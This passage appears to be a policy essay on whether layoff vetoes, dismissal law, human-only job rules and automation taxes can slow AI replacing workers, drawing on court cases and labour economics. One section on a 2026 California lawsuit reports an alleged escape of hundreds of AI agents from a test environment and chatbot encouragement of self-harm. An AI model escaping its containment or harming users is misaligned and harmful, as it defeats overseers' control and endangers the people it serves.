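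Korean law has since become more favourable to such a demand. An amendment to the Trade Union and Labour Relations Adjustment Act, known as the "Yellow Envelope" law, took effect on 10 March 2026. Previously, a lawful strike had to concern the terms of employment themselves, and courts generally treated restructuring as a matter for management. The definition of a labour dispute now includes disagreements over business decisions that affect working conditions. The amendment also limits the damages that employers can claim from strikers and lets subcontractors' workers bargain with a client company that in practice controls their conditions.

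Under the labour ministry's guidelines, workers cannot normally strike over an investment itself, but they can strike over layoffs or transfers that will foreseeably follow from it. So Hyundai's union would have a fairly good case for striking over the jobs that Atlas robots displace, and a weaker one for striking over the purchase of the robots. But the union may not be able to stop the first deployment, because Hyundai plans to start with its plant in the US state of Georgia, where the workers have no union.

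## Can the state forbid the layoffs or reserve jobs for humans?

Dockworkers can keep robots out of a port by contract, but most workers have no union strong enough to do that. A government can act for them by requiring a public authority's permission before layoffs take effect (prior authorisation) or by reserving certain work for people by law. The EU's highest court and India's Supreme Court both accept that a state may refuse layoffs or closures, although each has struck down a badly designed veto. Most laws that reserve work for people aim at safety or quality and have little to do with a right to work.

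### The Greek cement plant

In March 2013 the board of AGET Iraklis, a Greek cement company, decided to close its plant at Chalkida, where 236 people worked. Demand had fallen, and the company's two other plants could take over production. The company invited the union to two meetings, but the union attended neither. In April the company asked the labour minister to approve the layoffs.

Greek law gave employers and workers 20 days to agree on collective layoffs. If they failed, the minister or the local prefect could refuse some or all of them after assessing three criteria:

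- conditions in the labour market;
- the situation of the undertaking;
- the interests of the national economy.

The minister refused to authorize the layoffs. Ministry officials had objected that the company had no plan to move the workers to its other plants and that unemployment, then nearly 27%, was still rising. An advisory council had found the company's reasons too vague. AGET Iraklis sued, and Greece's highest administrative court asked the EU court whether such a veto was lawful.

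In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a country may let a public authority veto collective layoffs. The EU directive on collective redundancies requires an employer to consult workers' representatives, notify a public authority and normally wait 30 days, but it leaves the reasons for layoffs to each country. The veto becomes unlawful if the authority uses it so broadly that employers can never carry out layoffs in practice. The company argued that this had happened in Greece and that unions had therefore stopped negotiating. The EU court left that question to the Greek court.

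The company also had two rights under EU law. Freedom of establishment, the right of a company from one EU country to set up business in another, applied because the French group Lafarge owned 89% of AGET Iraklis. Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also protected its freedom to conduct a business. The judges found that the Greek veto seriously interfered with both, since foreign companies will be warier of entering a country where they cannot later shrink. Among the company's freedoms, they listed planning layoffs because of "new working arrangements" unrelated to demand. That description fits an insurer that automates its claims department more closely than it fits AGET Iraklis, which made cement.

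A state may restrict these freedoms for a good enough reason, and Article 16 is one of the Charter's weaker rights. It recognises the freedom to conduct a business only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices", and the court accepts a broad range of public restrictions on it. On the workers' side, the judges relied on Article 30, which protects against unjustified dismissal. They did not use Article 15, the right to engage in work and pursue a freely chosen occupation, although it is the Charter's nearest equivalent to the right to work. Article 15 helps people whom the state has shut out of a profession, but it does not guarantee that anyone keeps a job.

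The judges accepted a state veto over layoffs in principle because it sets conditions on layoffs without banning them, it can protect workers, and they saw no milder measure that would clearly work as well.

The court then rejected all three Greek criteria. The interests of the national economy could not count, because under EU law a purely economic aim cannot justify a restriction on freedom of establishment. A minister could legitimately consider the other two, but the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-201/15* (2016), describes them as "very general and imprecise". An employer could not tell in advance when the minister would refuse, and a judge had no standard for reviewing the refusal. The unemployment rate made no difference, because neither the directive nor the treaty has an exception for a crisis. In 2017 Greece gave up the veto and kept only a check that the employer has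 followed the consultation procedure.

The ruling may not protect every employer. A Greek company with Greek owners and no cross-border business could hardly rely on freedom of establishment, and the Charter binds a state only when it acts within the scope of EU law. Such a company would probably have to rely on the Greek constitution.

### A veto that might pass

Prior authorisation can work with precise criteria, as it does in the Netherlands. A Dutch employer that wants to dismiss even one worker for economic reasons, without the worker's consent, normally needs a permit from the UWV, the public employee insurance agency. The UWV checks that the post will be gone for at least 26 weeks, and that the employer selected the right person and could not move her to another post within a reasonable time, even with training. Its guidelines accept technological change as a reason for dismissal,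 so an insurer that replaces staff with software that works would normally get its permits.

A legislature that wanted to slow replacement by AI could go further. A rule drafted to meet the objections in AGET Iraklis might look like this:

1. An employer needs permission to dismiss 20 or more people within 90 days because an AI system will do their work.
2. The authority may refuse only if the system is not yet doing that work, if the employer has vacant posts that the workers could fill after six months' training, or if it has not offered the severance pay fixed by the law.
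3. Where regional unemployment is above 10%, the authority may spread the dismissals over a year.
4. The authority must give written reasons within 30 days, and its silence counts as permission.
5. The employer can appeal to a court that may re-examine the facts.
6. An employer that would otherwise become insolvent is exempt.

Suppose the insurer with 200 claims handlers satisfied the second condition in a region with high unemployment. Replacing everyone would save it 8 million a year, so spreading the dismissals evenly over a year would cost it about 4 million. After that, it would save the full 8 million every year. The handlers would gain some months' pay and a better chance of finding another job, but not permanent jobs.

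A stricter law could refuse permission whenever AI was the reason for the layoffs. That rule would be clear, and a government could argue that employers would keep their freedom to lay people off for every other reason. But the EU judges required a fair balance as well as clear criteria, and a flat refusal would ignore how much the employer needed the change and how well it treated its staff. The employer would probably win a legal challenge. It might not even need to sue, since it could wait for a drop in premiums and cite that as the reason instead.

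### France: when only survival justifies a layoff

In December 2001, the French parliament tried to narrow the grounds for layoffs rather than create a veto over them. Under Article 107 of its social reform law, technological change could justify a dismissal only if it threatened the company's survival. Economic difficulties had to be serious and impossible to overcome by any other means, and a reorganisation had to be indispensable to keep the business going. Communist deputies, who had backed the amendment, explained in a later bill that it was meant to stop layoffs made to please the stock market, and said that economic dismissals had risen by 38.2% in 2001.

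France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, struck down the definition on 12 January 2002, before it took effect. In *Loi de modernisation sociale* (2002), the court accepted that parliament may limit the freedom of enterprise to protect the right to obtain employment, which is in the preamble to the 1946 constitution, as long as the limits are not disproportionate to that aim. It had three objections to the definition. The closed list left out ordinary reasons for layoffs, such as shutting the business down. A company could not reorganise early to avoid larger layoffs later. And labour judges would have to choose between business strategies, because they would be deciding whether the company could have solved its problems in some other way. Together, these constraints allowed layoffs only when the company's survival was at stake, which the court called a "manifestly excessive"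 burden.

None of the three objections was specifically about technology. A law that tightened only the technological-change ground for layoffs might have a better chance, although the objection about acting early would still apply. Such a law could matter a good deal to workers. When Infopro Digital's two subsidiaries announced the end of their sub-editors' posts, for example, they were too profitable to claim that AI endangered their survival.

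Unions took the ruling badly. Saramito (2002), in the CGT union confederation's law journal, reported considerable emotion among workers. According to an Assemblée nationale paper on dismissal law, the ruling allows a company to reorganise to stay competitive even when its survival is not in danger.

The same judges left much of the reform intact, though. Before laying workers off, an employer must make every effort to train and adapt them, and must look for another post for them in the company or its group. Consultations became longer, with a mediator available when a closure would cost at least 100 jobs. A company with more than 1,000 employees that closes a site has to spend between two and four months' minimum wage per lost job on local employment. The judges also rejected an equality challenge to higher severance pay, which parliament had introduced to discourage economic layoffs. Parliament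 could therefore rely on the right to employment to make layoffs much more expensive, but not to limit them to companies whose survival was at stake.

### India: a veto struck down, then a veto upheld

In 1976 India's parliament required large industrial employers to get government permission before closing or laying people off. Excel Wear, a Bombay garment exporter with about 400 workers, applied to close in 1977, citing violence and illegal strikes, an account its workers disputed. The state government refused, saying that closure would harm the public interest.

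The Supreme Court struck down the closure rule in *Excel Wear Etc vs Union Of India & Ors* (1978). Judge N.L. Untwalia explained that the right to close a business is part of the constitutional right to carry one on, though the state may reasonably restrict it. He found this restriction unreasonable because officials did not have to give reasons and nobody could appeal. Officials could also cite the public interest to refuse any closure, since every closure puts people out of work. A refusal might force an owner to lose money year after year, without regard for creditors and small shareholders. Counsel defending the law had argued that compensation can never replace a job saved. Untwalia answered that, if so, no closure could ever be lawful, and he suggested different levels of compensation for different situations.

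The court upheld the corresponding rule for layoffs fourteen years later. Agrawal (1992), in *Workmen Of Meenakshi Mills Ltd. vs Meenakshi Mills Ltd*, wrote that officials deciding on layoffs had to investigate the facts, hear both sides and give reasons. If they did not decide within three months, the employer automatically had permission. Officials could approve some of the layoffs and refuse others, and they could take account of unemployment in the industry or the state. Employers could challenge a refusal in the High Court.

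The freedom to close a business seems to deserve more protection than the freedom to lay people off. An owner who may not close is trapped in the business, while one who may not lay people off can still run it, though less profitably. Employers had argued the opposite, because a business that lays people off is still running.

The layoff rule contained no list of criteria, and Agrawal did not think it needed one, since officials had to examine the facts and justify their decision. In 2016 the EU judges took the opposite view, holding that court review could not make up for vague criteria. Under Agrawal's reasoning, the Greek veto might well have survived.

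In 1982, Parliament rewrote the closure rule and lowered the threshold for the permission rules from 300 workers to 100. The Supreme Court upheld the new closure rule in 2002, according to the law firm IndiaLaw. In June 2025, in a case about a biscuit factory, it again held that the right to close exists but is subject to reasonable restrictions, as Verdictum's *Article 19(1)(g) Includes Right To Shut Down A Business* reports. The owner had applied for permission almost six years earlier, in August 2019 (Supreme Court of India, 2025).

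India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, still requires employers to get government permission for layoffs and give three months' notice or pay, according to the text reproduced by ICAI, the Indian accountants' institute. But the Code raises the threshold for permission back to 300 workers, and governments can raise it further without new legislation. A factory with 200 workers that needed permission under the old rule may no longer need it. The rule was written for factories, mines and plantations, so it does little for people in offices and call centres, whose work AI can often do.

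### The case for and against a veto

The best argument for a veto is that an employer does not pay the full cost of its layoffs. If the insurer is the main employer in a small town, its 200 dismissals will also cost the state unemployment benefits, lower house prices and take customers from local shops. An official who has to approve the dismissals can consider these losses, while the insurer has no financial reason to. A veto also applies before the jobs are lost. A court that finds a dismissal unlawful two years later can award money, but by then the department has gone. Workers who know that the authority might refuse can also bargain better for training or a slower timetable.

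That bargaining power has a drawback, which showed up at Chalkida. If a ministry always refuses to allow layoffs, the workers have no reason to negotiate, and even an employer that must cut jobs gets no agreement.

Opponents usually cite companies in trouble, as Untwalia did. This objection is weaker for AI, because many companies that replace people with software are profitable and want to be more so. An exemption for companies near insolvency would cover the worst cases, but it might come too late. A new rival that has never employed a claims handler has nobody to lay off, so it could undercut the insurer from the start. The insurer might lose customers for several years before it qualified for the exemption, and then dismiss its handlers with much less money for severance. The French judges had the same worry about companies that are not allowed to act early.

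The insurer could also keep its existing handlers, as the law requires, and open its next claims department in a country without a veto. The EU judges made a similar point about foreign investors. A veto is therefore most defensible as a temporary measure, where the employer can't easily move and can withstand the delay. Public services, utilities and hospitals meet these conditions better than insurers do.

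### Work that only a person may do

A law that reserves work for people directly restricts the decision to deploy AI. It is also harder to avoid by moving, because it usually applies based on where the customer is. A company can process Illinois insurance claims from abroad, but it can't avoid an Illinois rule about how it treats patients in Illinois.

In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. An AI system may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client, though professionals may use AI for administrative work. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000. The act's stated purpose is to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. Its purpose clause doesn't mention jobs, but the state's licensing department said when announcing the law that it would also protect the jobs of mental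 health workers.

Similarly, a 2024 California law requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the minimum qualifications for faculty. Although written as a qualification rule, it keeps a human in charge of each course. A college could still use AI to teach more students per instructor.

California has twice come close to reserving jobs for truck drivers. Its legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks. The Teamsters union backed them, and supporters cited both safety and jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills because he thought existing regulation was sufficient. In his 2023 veto, he directed the state's labour agency to look at ways to soften the effect of driverless trucks on employment.

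India's road transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2017 and again in 2023 that he would not allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. This is the clearest case of a government keeping out a technology to protect jobs, but it is a minister's policy, and no Indian statute reserves driving for people for that purpose. Since 2019 the government has been able to exempt vehicles from the motor vehicle law to promote innovation, so a later minister could allow driverless cars without going to parliament.

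Brazil reserves a job for humans by law, though the machine involved is much simpler than AI. A law passed in 2000 bans self-service fuel pumps nationwide, so attendants still fill drivers' tanks. Its supporters wanted to protect the attendants' jobs.

The stated purpose affects how long such a law lasts and how well it stands up in court. A rule justified only by safety loses its basis if the machine becomes safer than the person, for example if driverless trucks came to have far fewer crashes than human drivers. A law that openly protects jobs doesn't have this problem, but judges may see it as favouritism towards one trade. American federal appeals courts disagree on whether protecting a trade is enough reason to uphold a law. Courts in Cincinnati and New Orleans struck down state rules under which only funeral directors could sell coffins, while one in Denver upheld such a rule in Oklahoma.

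In the EU, a state that reserves jobs for humans might be on safer legal ground citing worker protection than safety. The EU's AI Act sets common safety requirements for AI systems, which leaves member states less room for their own, but it expressly lets them keep or adopt laws that are more favourable to workers as regards employers' use of AI. That provision refers to protecting workers' *rights*, and it is unclear whether this covers a rule that a person must do the job. A state relying on it would still have to respect the freedom to conduct a business, and a ban covering a whole occupation would need a much stronger justification than a required consultation or delay.

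### The California suit against AI developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want an order against both developing and deploying new models.

Such an order would restrict AI far more than any veto on layoffs, but the claim for it does not depend on a right to work. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's statute against unfair business practices. It opens with the escape of hundreds of OpenAI agents from their test environment in July, and the harms it puts first are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic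 Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment. It also describes suits against OpenAI by Florida and a group of eight other states. Florida has asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the eight states want to stop self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. Those cases allege harm to ChatGPT's users, such as encouragement to self-harm.

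A union would find it difficult to use the unfair competition statute against automation. The statute lets a court stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a private plaintiff must show that she lost money or property because of them. A dismissed claims handler could easily show a loss. But no California law generally forbids replacing her with software, so she would have to persuade a judge that a lawful replacement was unfair. Even a complete victory for the nonprofits might not help her, because an order against new models would let the insurer keep using its existing ones.

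## Do legal limits on dismissal and technology preserve jobs?

Dismissal rules help people keep the jobs they have, at least for a while. Economists have found little evidence that the rules raise the total number of jobs, and one of the most careful studies found that they lowered it. The people harmed are mostly job seekers, because an employer that finds it hard to dismiss staff can stop hiring and automate instead.

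Much less evidence exists on rules that restrict the technology itself. The French consultation orders are recent, and the best-documented one, at Infopro Digital, did not stop the company from announcing job cuts the next year.

### Why a firing cost can reduce hiring

An employer that expects dismissals to be expensive has a reason to keep workers it would otherwise dismiss, but also a reason to hire fewer. Suppose the insurer with 200 claims handlers is considering hiring a beginner at 50,000 a year and expects software to take over her work in two years. If the law requires a payment of 10,000 when the insurer dismisses her, she will cost an average of 55,000 a year. Some beginners worth hiring at 50,000 will then be too expensive. The same payment also makes the insurer a little slower to dismiss its existing handlers. Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger.

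If workers value job security at exactly what it costs the employer, they will in principle accept pay that is lower by that amount, and the number of jobs will stay the same.

### American court rulings

In the 1970s and 1980s, American state courts created exceptions to employment at will, and because they did so at different times, economists could compare states. Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2006), in *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, studied three:

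- Under the *implied-contract* exception, an employer that has implicitly promised to dismiss people only for good cause, for example in a staff handbook, must keep the promise.
- The *public-policy* exception forbids dismissing someone for things like serving on a jury or refusing to commit perjury.
- The *good-faith* exception mostly stops employers from dismissing someone just before a commission or pension falls due.

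The data came from a government survey of about 100,000 adults a month, from 1978 to 1999. For each exception, the economists measured the change in employment from the two years before a state adopted it to the second and third years after. They compared this with the change over the same period in states that had adopted none of the three. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected all the states alike, such as a national recession.

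The implied-contract exception cut the share of working-age people with a job by about 1.6 to 1.7 percent. In a state where 70 of every 100 working-age people had jobs, that is roughly one fewer job per 100 people. Wages did not measurably change, so workers were not giving up pay in exchange for the protection. The other two exceptions had no robust effect. In the first years, the losses were largest among women and less-educated workers, who change jobs often. After four to seven years, they were larger among older and better-educated workers, who are the most likely to sue.

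This exception reduced employment even though it looks like the mildest of the three. Workers could recover only their economic losses, and employers could often avoid it by rewriting their handbooks. But Autor and colleagues point out that it could cover a company's entire workforce, and that its vague conditions left employers unsure when they could safely dismiss anyone. If the vagueness is what deterred hiring, a clear rule might eliminate fewer jobs than a vague one that is no stricter. That would be a practical argument for the precision that the EU court demanded of Greece on legal grounds.

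Of two earlier studies of the same rulings, one found employment losses of 3 percent or more and the other found no significant effect. Autor and colleagues trace the large estimate to a statistical method that picked up regional trends from before the rulings. They trace the finding of no significant effect to a list of cases that left out the first important ruling in 20 of 94 instances.

None of this research was about automation. A company whose software really has taken over a job would probably have good cause to dismiss the worker, even under the implied-contract exception. The study therefore measures how employers respond to the fear of lawsuits. A rule that stopped them from replacing people could have a different effect.

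A companion paper, *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (Autor, Kerr and Kugler, 2007), used Census Bureau records of individual workplaces to study the effects of the state court rulings from 1970 to 1999. After a state adopted protections, firms hired and dismissed fewer people and fewer new firms opened. Existing plants used more capital per worker, while their total factor productivity (the output they got from a given amount of labour and capital together) fell. The increase in capital suggests that employers bought more equipment because employing people had become riskier, so dismissal law may not hold back automation. But employment also grew strongly, which does not fit the theory, and Autor, Kerr and Kugler call their findings tentative.

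### India and the problem of scoring laws

The best-known evidence against strict labour law comes from India, where states can amend the national Industrial Disputes Act. In *Can Labor Regulation Hinder Economic Performance?*, Besley and Burgess (2003) scored each amendment in 16 states as favourable to workers or to employers, added up the scores, and compared them with manufacturing results from 1958 to 1992. According to Okudaira (2006), a Japanese review of the study, a pro-worker amendment lowered output per head in registered factories by nearly 19 percent, while output rose by 8.6 percent in unregistered workshops, which the act did not cover. Besley and Burgess also linked pro-worker amendments to lower factory employment and more urban poverty.

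These figures depend on a scoring method with serious problems. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Bogus Paper That Gutted Workers' Rights* is polemical, but its objections are specific. It lists amendments that the two economists misread or misdated, and objects that they gave one point each to changes of very different importance. They also ignored India's other labour laws, which often mattered more. The 19 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular rule.

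The evidence is even less clear for India's requirement that employers get government permission for layoffs, the rule closest to a veto over automation. In *Labour Market Regulation and Industrial Performance in India*, Bhattacharjea (2006) reviewed studies of the 1976 and 1982 versions and found that their results were ambiguous and that they overlooked political and legal developments that undermine many of their conclusions. One likely example is the Supreme Court's 1978 decision to strike down the original closure rule.

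The growth of the unregistered workshops is the more plausible part of the Indian result, because it makes sense without a precise score. When a law covers only some producers, work tends to move to the others.

### Strict law and uncertain technology

Bartelsman, Gautier and De Wind (2016), in *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation*, compared industries across countries. In countries with strict dismissal law, the high-risk industries that contribute most to productivity growth were relatively small, and their productivity grew slowly. Countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the law was responsible. They propose a mechanism, using a model in which each firm chooses between a safe technology and a risky one. If the risky technology fails, the firm has to shed workers, and strict law makes that expensive, so more firms choose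 the safe technology.

Strict dismissal law should therefore make an insurer reluctant to hire 30 people for an experimental AI claims system, because it might have to dismiss them all with severance a year later. The delay would benefit existing claims handlers, but the country would have fewer jobs in building and running such systems. This effect and the American finding that dismissal protection led plants to buy more equipment could both be true if firms buy equipment they trust and avoid technology they don't. In that case, dismissal law would slow the adoption of AI while it was unreliable and might speed it up once it worked.

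### German robots

Germany has strict dismissal law, works councils and one of the highest densities of industrial robots in the world. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Suedekum and Woessner, 2018) used employment records from 1994 to 2014 to estimate how robots affected jobs there. It calculated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry installed, so areas with many car plants counted as highly exposed. Exposed areas lost manufacturing jobs but gained about as many in business services, so total employment did not change. *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues) estimated that each robot led to the loss of two manufacturing jobs.

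In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), automation went together with more stable employment for existing factory workers, because many took over new tasks in the same plants. The loss fell mostly on young people entering the labour market, who did not get the factory jobs they would have expected.

The study can't show whether German labour law caused this pattern, because every area in it had the same law. The pattern is what one would expect if dismissing people is expensive and works councils bargain for retraining, but strong unions, apprenticeships or an export boom could also explain it. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that robots reduced total employment in exposed areas of the United States, where employers can dismiss people easily. The two countries differ in so many other ways, though, that this is weak evidence about the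 law's effect.

Worker representation does not seem to stop employers from using robots. In a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots. Representatives may make automation easier to introduce by negotiating terms that staff will accept.

The economist Leon Huetsch compared local labour markets in the United States since 1980. Where more of the workers exposed to automation belonged to unions, young workers lost more pay and employment relative to older workers, and total employment in the exposed jobs fell faster. He argues that firms that can't easily lay people off hire fewer instead, and that they start before they automate because they expect to have difficulty dismissing new hires later. If he is right, protection against dismissal can make job losses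 happen sooner.

### Jobs that nobody advertises

Dismissal law protects existing employment contracts, so it does nothing for people who were never hired. Most of the recent loss of white-collar work in the United States seems to come from a lack of hiring rather than from dismissals. According to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers say that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

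They also warn that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The timing supports this, since white-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have automated much. The size of the gap also depends on which years' growth is extended. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, extends growth from 2015 to 2019 instead and finds a gap about twice as large.

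Other evidence points to AI more directly. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely moved in the economy as a whole. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from the largest American payroll company, up to September 2025. It finds that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. The study controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, so an interest rate rise that made a company cut back everywhere can't easily explain the result. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than helping someone do it, and they remained when the study left out technology companies.

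Recent graduates show a similar pattern. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that among graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

In the payroll data, employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady, even though employers could have dismissed most of them at will. A strict dismissal law would therefore have changed little, because it would have protected workers who kept their jobs anyway. A few rules apply to a position regardless of who holds it, such as minimum staffing for Hollywood writers and laws that reserve therapy for licensed people. These can help beginners because the employer must fill the position.

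Dismissal law constrains a new company even less. Suppose a rival insurer opens with software that costs 10,000 a year for each handler it replaces, and ten people to supervise it. It would do the work of the old insurer's 200 handlers for 2.5 million a year, while the old insurer pays 10 million. With that difference in costs, the old insurer's jobs would probably not last long, however strict the law. Dismissal protection does seem to have held back new companies in the American states. But it would do so by making founders nervous about hiring, and a company that plans to employ only ten people has little reason to be nervous.

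### Do the lessons from robots apply to AI?

Firms seem to adjust to AI as they did to robots, by not hiring, since the American data on AI show the same burden on the young as the German data on robots. The reassuring part of the German result applies less well to AI. Areas that lost factory jobs made up for them in business services, but that sector employs many clerks, analysts and programmers whose work AI can do, so it isn't obvious where replacement jobs would come from.

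The pace is also different. German firms installed robots over two decades, which gave workers time to move into new tasks and let firms shrink mostly through retirement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measure AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On largely software tasks, this length was about an hour in March 2025 and has reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set. It doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold a year.

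*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, though the time horizons themselves were less certain. A bigger question for jobs is whether the tests resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with figures on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure has been growing more slowly than the chart implies.

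The legal duties that work best for existing workers, to retrain them and find them other posts, would run into problems even if AI improved much more slowly than the pace METR reports. If the insurer spends six months teaching its handlers to deal with disputed claims, then at METR's rate the tasks that models can complete will be about three times as long when the course ends. Some of the new posts might then be as easy to automate as the old ones.

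Employers don't adopt technology as fast as laboratories improve it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) attributes the modest effects of generative AI on employment by then to slow adjustment, since companies have to reorganise work, train people and make other investments before they benefit from the software. Labour law could add to the delay, and it may matter most at this stage, while the other obstacles remain.

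Nobody seems to have measured whether legal limits preserve jobs when employers adopt AI. Most studies of AI and hiring are American, and economists have not compared similar employers using similar tools under strict and lenient rules. France offers a possible test because companies there must consult works councils on new technology once they have 50 employees. If this duty protects jobs, companies just above the threshold should adopt AI later and keep more staff than companies just below it. The comparison would be imperfect because other French obligations also begin at 50 employees, and some firms stay at 49 to avoid them.

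## Would a tax on automation constrain deployment better than a right?

A tax on automation software would apply to a new insurer that opens with software and ten supervisors, while dismissal law does not. The employer would also pay the tax every year, but compensates a dismissed worker only once. A tax could therefore in principle hold back AI more effectively than the rights that workers have enforced so far, but only at a high rate. Where AI does a job for a fifth of the salary, the tax would have to be several times the price of the software to make hiring a person the cheaper choice. The rates that economists recommend and legislators propose are well below that.

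### What a tax does to the insurer's sums

Suppose the insurer wants to replace an office of 100 claims handlers, who cost 50,000 a year each, or 5 million in all. The software might cost 10,000 a year per job, or it might be a specialised system that costs 42,000. Parliament is considering two measures. One is compensation of 25,000, which the insurer would pay once to each handler it dismisses. The other is an automation tax, meaning a tax on machines, software or AI use that replaces labour, at 10,000 a year for each job the software does. The insurer expects to use the system for five years. Ignoring interest, its sums look like this:

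| | Software at 10,000 per job | Software at 42,000 per job |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving with neither measure | 4 million | 0.8 million |
| Time needed to recover the compensation | 7.5 months | just over 3 years |
| Five-year gain with compensation | 17.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Five-year gain with the tax | 15 million | a loss of 1 million |

The compensation doesn't change the decision at either software price, but it gives the insurer a reason to wait, because a handler who resigns or retires gets none. The more expensive software saves only 8,000 a year on a handler's post, so the insurer saves money by keeping anyone it expects to leave within about three years. With the cheaper software, it would wait at most seven and a half months.

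The tax changes the decision about the more expensive system, because it turns a saving of 8,000 per job into a loss of 2,000. It does not stop the insurer from buying the cheaper one. That would take a tax of more than 40,000 a year per job, four times that system's price. If prices are falling, a fixed tax only delays the purchase of the more expensive system. If that system became 10% cheaper in a year, it would cost 37,800, and the insurer would buy it and pay the tax.

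Compensation goes to the handlers, while the tax goes to the state and reaches the handlers only if parliament decides to spend it on them. If every insurer pays the same tax, policyholders will probably bear part of it through higher premiums. A tax that stops automation raises no revenue, but the state keeps the income and payroll taxes on 100 salaries.

### The case for a tax, and the rates it supports

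The best-known argument starts from existing taxes. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent, and software and equipment at about 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) still gives the current rates as 25.5 percent for labour and 5 percent for software and equipment.

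If labor is taxed at 25.5 percent, a claims handler who costs the insurer 50,000 keeps 37,250. If software can do her work for 45,000, the insurer saves 5,000 by replacing her, but settling claims now costs the economy more, because she was willing to do the job for 37,250. Acemoglu and his colleagues call automation that displaces workers without much gain in productivity "so-so automation".

Their preferred remedy is to tax labour less, at about 18 percent, and capital more, at about 27 percent, which raises employment by 4 percent in their model. They find that if a government can't do that, an automation tax of 10.15 percent would raise employment by 1.14 percent. Under such a tax, employers automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15 percent. For the insurer, the software would have to cost less than about 44,900, and both systems in the example cost less than that.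 The tax would stop only replacements that save little, as the economists intended.

These figures come from a model of the economy of the 2010s, not from a country that tried the tax. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objects that the argument leaves out the useful work people do after a machine takes over their old task. Another think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF (2020)), attacked a related proposal from MIT, arguing that higher taxes on machinery would lower wage growth. That objection applies less well to a tax aimed only at replacing people. Acemoglu and his colleagues would combine a 12.9 percent automation tax with a slightly lower general tax on capital, so a program that helped a handler work faster would become cheaper. In their model, the combination raises employment by 1.59 percent, provided that tax inspectors can tell software that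 replaces workers from software that helps them.

A second argument concerns people who are too old to change occupation. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help the routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what kind of work they could do. If it were too generous to people on low incomes, well-paid workers could cut their hours and collect the same help. A tax on robots narrows the pay gap between the two groups, which makes it easier to direct help to the routine workers.

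The best tax rate on robots in this model is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after. It then falls to zero because, by then, the older routine workers have retired and younger people chose their occupations knowing about robots. On software that costs 10,000, a 5.1 percent tax adds 510 a year. This reason for letting the tax expire looks weaker for AI than for robots. A student in 2018 could avoid routine work by learning to program, but programming is now among the jobs in which AI seems to be displacing beginners.

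Costinot and Werning, economists at MIT, reached an even lower rate with a different method. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* uses evidence on how much robots had changed wages at each income level, and makes few assumptions about the technology itself. Their best tax is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). They also found that the rate may fall as automation spreads, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". Their evidence was about industrial robots, though, so judging whether the same rate suits AI would require new estimates of AI's effect on wages.

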